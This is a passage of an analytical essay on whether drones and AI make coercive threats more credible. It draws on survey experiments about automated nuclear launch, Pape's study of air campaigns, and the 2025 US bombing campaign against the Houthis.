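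Among 800 British adults, automation raised the estimated chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, although 42–47 per cent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with about 1,060 more adults, but removed the sentence stating outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. A third experiment, with 117 members of the British Parliament, also gave some support to the theory, but the three experiments' results were not fully consistent.

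To the extent that automation made the threat more believable here, it did so by tying Putin's hands. He had apparently given up the power to stop the threat from being carried out, at an obvious risk of accidental nuclear war. AI-guided drones don't have this effect if a commander can recall them. A state would have to let them attack automatically and convince its opponent that it had, which few governments would want to do over a minor dispute on another continent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Zegart's argument, in which AI makes a threat credible by making it cheap to carry out.

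Hypothetical scenarios are good at isolating a cause. Lin-Greenberg could give two teams the same crisis and change only the aircraft, which no historian can do. But participants don't risk losing a friend, an election or a country, as people in a real crisis might. Schwartz and Horowitz also told their respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was lying. And a 30-minute game can't reproduce the months or years over which Zegart argues that one side tires before the other.

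### Pape on coercion from the air

Crewed bombers gave states a way to hurt distant opponents without invading them long before drones did, so their record is the best historical guide. Robert Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns for *Bombing to Win* (1996). As Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* summarizes it, Pape compared four methods:

- **Punishment** hurts the population or economy until the government gives in.
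- **Risk** raises the damage in steps, so that the target fears what comes next.
- **Decapitation** kills leaders or cuts them off from their forces.
- **Denial** makes the target's military plan unworkable.

Denial had by far the best record. A government that can bear heavy losses may still give in once it sees that it can't win what it is fighting for. This suggests that AI would help coercion most by finding the things an enemy's plan depends on, such as tanks massing for an invasion, and much less by only lengthening the list of targets.

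Critics have questioned whether the cases can be classified so clearly. In December 1972 American bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam soon signed a peace agreement. Chamberlain counts this as a successful threat. Pape attributes the agreement to the damage done to North Vietnam's conventional offensive, rather than to fear of more punishment. Sechser doubts that it was a success at all, because Hanoi had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier and went on to conquer the South in 1975.

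Another reply is that denial is only one of several conditions for success. *Air Power as a Coercive Instrument* adds the ability to inflict increasing harm on the enemy while preventing it from responding in kind, and the ability to magnify threats from third parties, such as a rebellion at home. Zegart replies that Pape's cases all predate armed drones, and that punishment might work better if precise strikes made it fall reliably on the leaders who make the decisions. The 2026 war with Iran offers little support for that idea. Just Security argues that killing the supreme leader on the first night used up the campaign's greatest leverage before bargaining began and convinced the regime that its survival was at stake.

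Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, tested air power as a signal of resolve, using 210 attempts to make another state change its behaviour. Threats backed by a show of air power were less likely to succeed than those backed by ships or ground troops. Post argues that this is because aircraft cost less to send, are politically easier to withdraw and create less risk of a clash. This is the best statistical evidence that threats are less convincing when the force behind them is cheap and carries little risk, but states may also choose aircraft when they care less about a dispute. If so, the threats fail because the state making them lacks resolve, not because it chose aircraft. Cyber operations are cheaper still, and concessions followed about 3 per cent of incidents, but most of the incidents counted were espionage.

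### The campaign against the Houthis in 2025

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023 in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. On 15 March 2025 the United States started bombing them after they threatened to resume attacks on Israeli shipping. The stated goals were to restore freedom of navigation and end Houthi attacks on commercial ships (CTC Sentinel, 2025). During the 52-day campaign, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seventy waves, according to *What the End of the Houthi Campaign Means for U.S. Power* (Knights, 2025).

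The Jerusalem Post, citing *The New York Times*, put the cost of the first month at $1 billion, or about $33 million a day. The first week of bombing Iran a year later cost more than fifty times as much per day. Bilmes (2025) puts the cost of American operations against the Houthis and in the wider region at $2.76–4.95 billion for the fiscal year, when the United States also sent two carrier groups to protect shipping.

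Drones made up a large part of the losses. EurAsian Times reports that the Houthis destroyed seven Reapers in the first 30 days, at about $30 million each. At that rate, they would have destroyed 85 in a year, worth about $2.6 billion. Washington Examiner's *Is Trump's war with the Houthis really over?* reports about half a dozen Reapers lost over the campaign, along with three $60 million F-18 fighters lost in accidents.

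These losses undermine Zegart's argument as it applies to existing drones. Zegart put the price of a Reaper at about $12 million in 2014 and assumed that a state could keep such aircraft overhead for as long as it liked. After the losses over Iran in 2026, Defense Priorities' *U.S. losing Reaper drones in the Mideast without any clear plan* (2026) quotes the analyst Jennifer Kavanagh calling the Reaper "completely non-survivable in the Middle East". Stealthier drones might survive but would probably cost more. Kavanagh prefers very cheap reconnaissance drones that commanders expect to lose, though these couldn't do everything a Reaper does.

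The campaign ended with a deal that Oman brokered and Trump announced on 6 May. Long War Journal's *President Trump announces ceasefire between US and Houthis* (2025) reports Oman's statement that neither side would target the other, "including American vessels", in the Red Sea and the Bab al-Mandab Strait. Trump said the Houthis had "capitulated". ACLED (2025), which tracks armed conflicts, contrasts that claim with the mutual terms Oman described.

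Whether this was successful coercion depends on which American demand is used to judge it. Washington had said that the bombing would stop once the Houthis agreed to stop shooting at American ships and drones, and they did agree. But their threat to Israeli shipping had prompted the campaign, and Baird Maritime's *Depleted but still potent* reports that their chief negotiator would not rule out further attacks on vessels linked to Israel. Middle East Eye also understood that attacks on Israeli ships and territory would continue. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*.

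Pape's account fits this outcome well. The Houthis needed only an occasional missile or drone to frighten shipowners, so destroying a thousand targets didn't make their strategy unworkable. According to *The New York Times*, American intelligence officials saw only "some degradation" and thought the group could recover. Trump remarked on the Houthis' "great capacity to withstand punishment".

Costly-signal theory explains this outcome less well, since the United States risked pilots and two carrier groups and still got only part of what it wanted. The reported reasons for stopping included the cost and the danger to crews, after the Houthis nearly shot down several F-16s and F-35s. An entirely uncrewed force would have removed the danger to crews, but the campaign would still have been expensive and the Houthis would still not have changed their minds.

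### Tasks that still need people in place

Just Security attributes part of the difficulty to the nature of air power. Air strikes are separate events that the target can wait out, whereas an occupation or a blockade lasts until the target acts. Aircraft can also destroy a building without establishing what was inside. After two campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme, the location of much of its enriched uranium remained unverified, and a reliable count would need inspectors on the ground. The June 2026 agreement therefore depended on Iran's promise to dilute the material.

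Policing also needs people because a drone can follow a suspect or kill one, but it can't make an arrest, take a statement or settle a quarrel over a well. Drones can still reduce the number of people a government needs for repression. War on the Rocks points out that soldiers' unwillingness to fire on their fellow citizens has tended to limit autocratic repression, and that a regime with drones has far fewer soldiers to persuade. This mainly helps a regime at home, where it already has informers, courts and prisons, while a foreign power would have to bring or hire them.

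The United States has mostly hired others to fight on the ground. *Remote Warfare and the Retooling of American Primacy* (Biegon and Watts, 2022) describes how the country combined drones with special forces, contractors and local armies after the Iraq War. One Pentagon programme spent $1.3 billion between 2005 and 2010 on training and equipping partner forces in more than thirty countries. Remote warfare of this kind keeps American soldiers away from the fighting by relying on partners' soldiers, and those partners may have their own aims.

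People on the ground can also help convince an opponent that the harm will stop if it complies. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarizes a 2021 article by Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, which concludes that armed drones are poor tools of coercion in counterterrorism. Drones inflict heavy harm, but constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to communicate a clear demand or a believable promise of restraint. Troops can at least withdraw visibly from a village, whereas a militant who hears a drone overhead every day has little reason to think that surrendering a weapon will make it leave.

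Allies need reassurance too, and drones are poor at providing it because they put none of the protector's troops at risk. If the United States had defended West Germany with uncrewed vehicles, a Soviet attack would have destroyed only machines, and Lin-Greenberg's players would not go to war over a machine. Drones could therefore strengthen a defence while making it less certain that the protector would join the fight. A government that wanted both a stronger defence and a credible commitment would have to station people alongside the drones.

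### Whether sparing lives narrows the interest gradient

Drones and AI can reduce a state's losses in a distant war without flattening the loss-of-interest gradient, which concerns the state's willingness to bear those losses. Suppose a government's interest in a dispute is worth 100 at home and falls by 8 for every 1,000 km, and that it expects losses of 60 from fighting, including 40 from casualties. The government will fight up to 5,000 km away. If uncrewed weapons halve the casualties, expected losses fall to 40 and the limit moves to 7,500 km, but interest still falls by 8 per 1,000 km.

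The gain resembles the lower entry fee in Adamson and Kimbrough's experiment, which drew players into more distant fights without changing the cost of distance. The gain may also draw governments into disputes they care less about. Boyle argues that drones change how political leaders calculate risk and gradually expand their goals. A government at the new limit of 7,500 km has an interest worth only 40, and any unexpected expense would make the war not worth continuing. An opponent fighting at home, with an interest of 100, has good reason to hold out until such an expense arises.

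To test whether drones change the gradient itself, researchers could vary both distance and whether the campaign is crewed in the same experiment, which neither Lin-Greenberg nor Schwartz and Horowitz did. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents would support a crewed campaign in a nearby country and 30 per cent in a distant one. If drones raised both figures by 10 points, support would still fall by 30 points with distance. If they raised the nearby figure to 65 per cent and the distant one to 50, the gap would halve, which would be evidence of a flatter gradient. The questions would also have to mention the harms that drones don't prevent, since an opponent that can't kill the attacker's soldiers can still raise fuel prices in the attacker's country, as Iran did in 2026.
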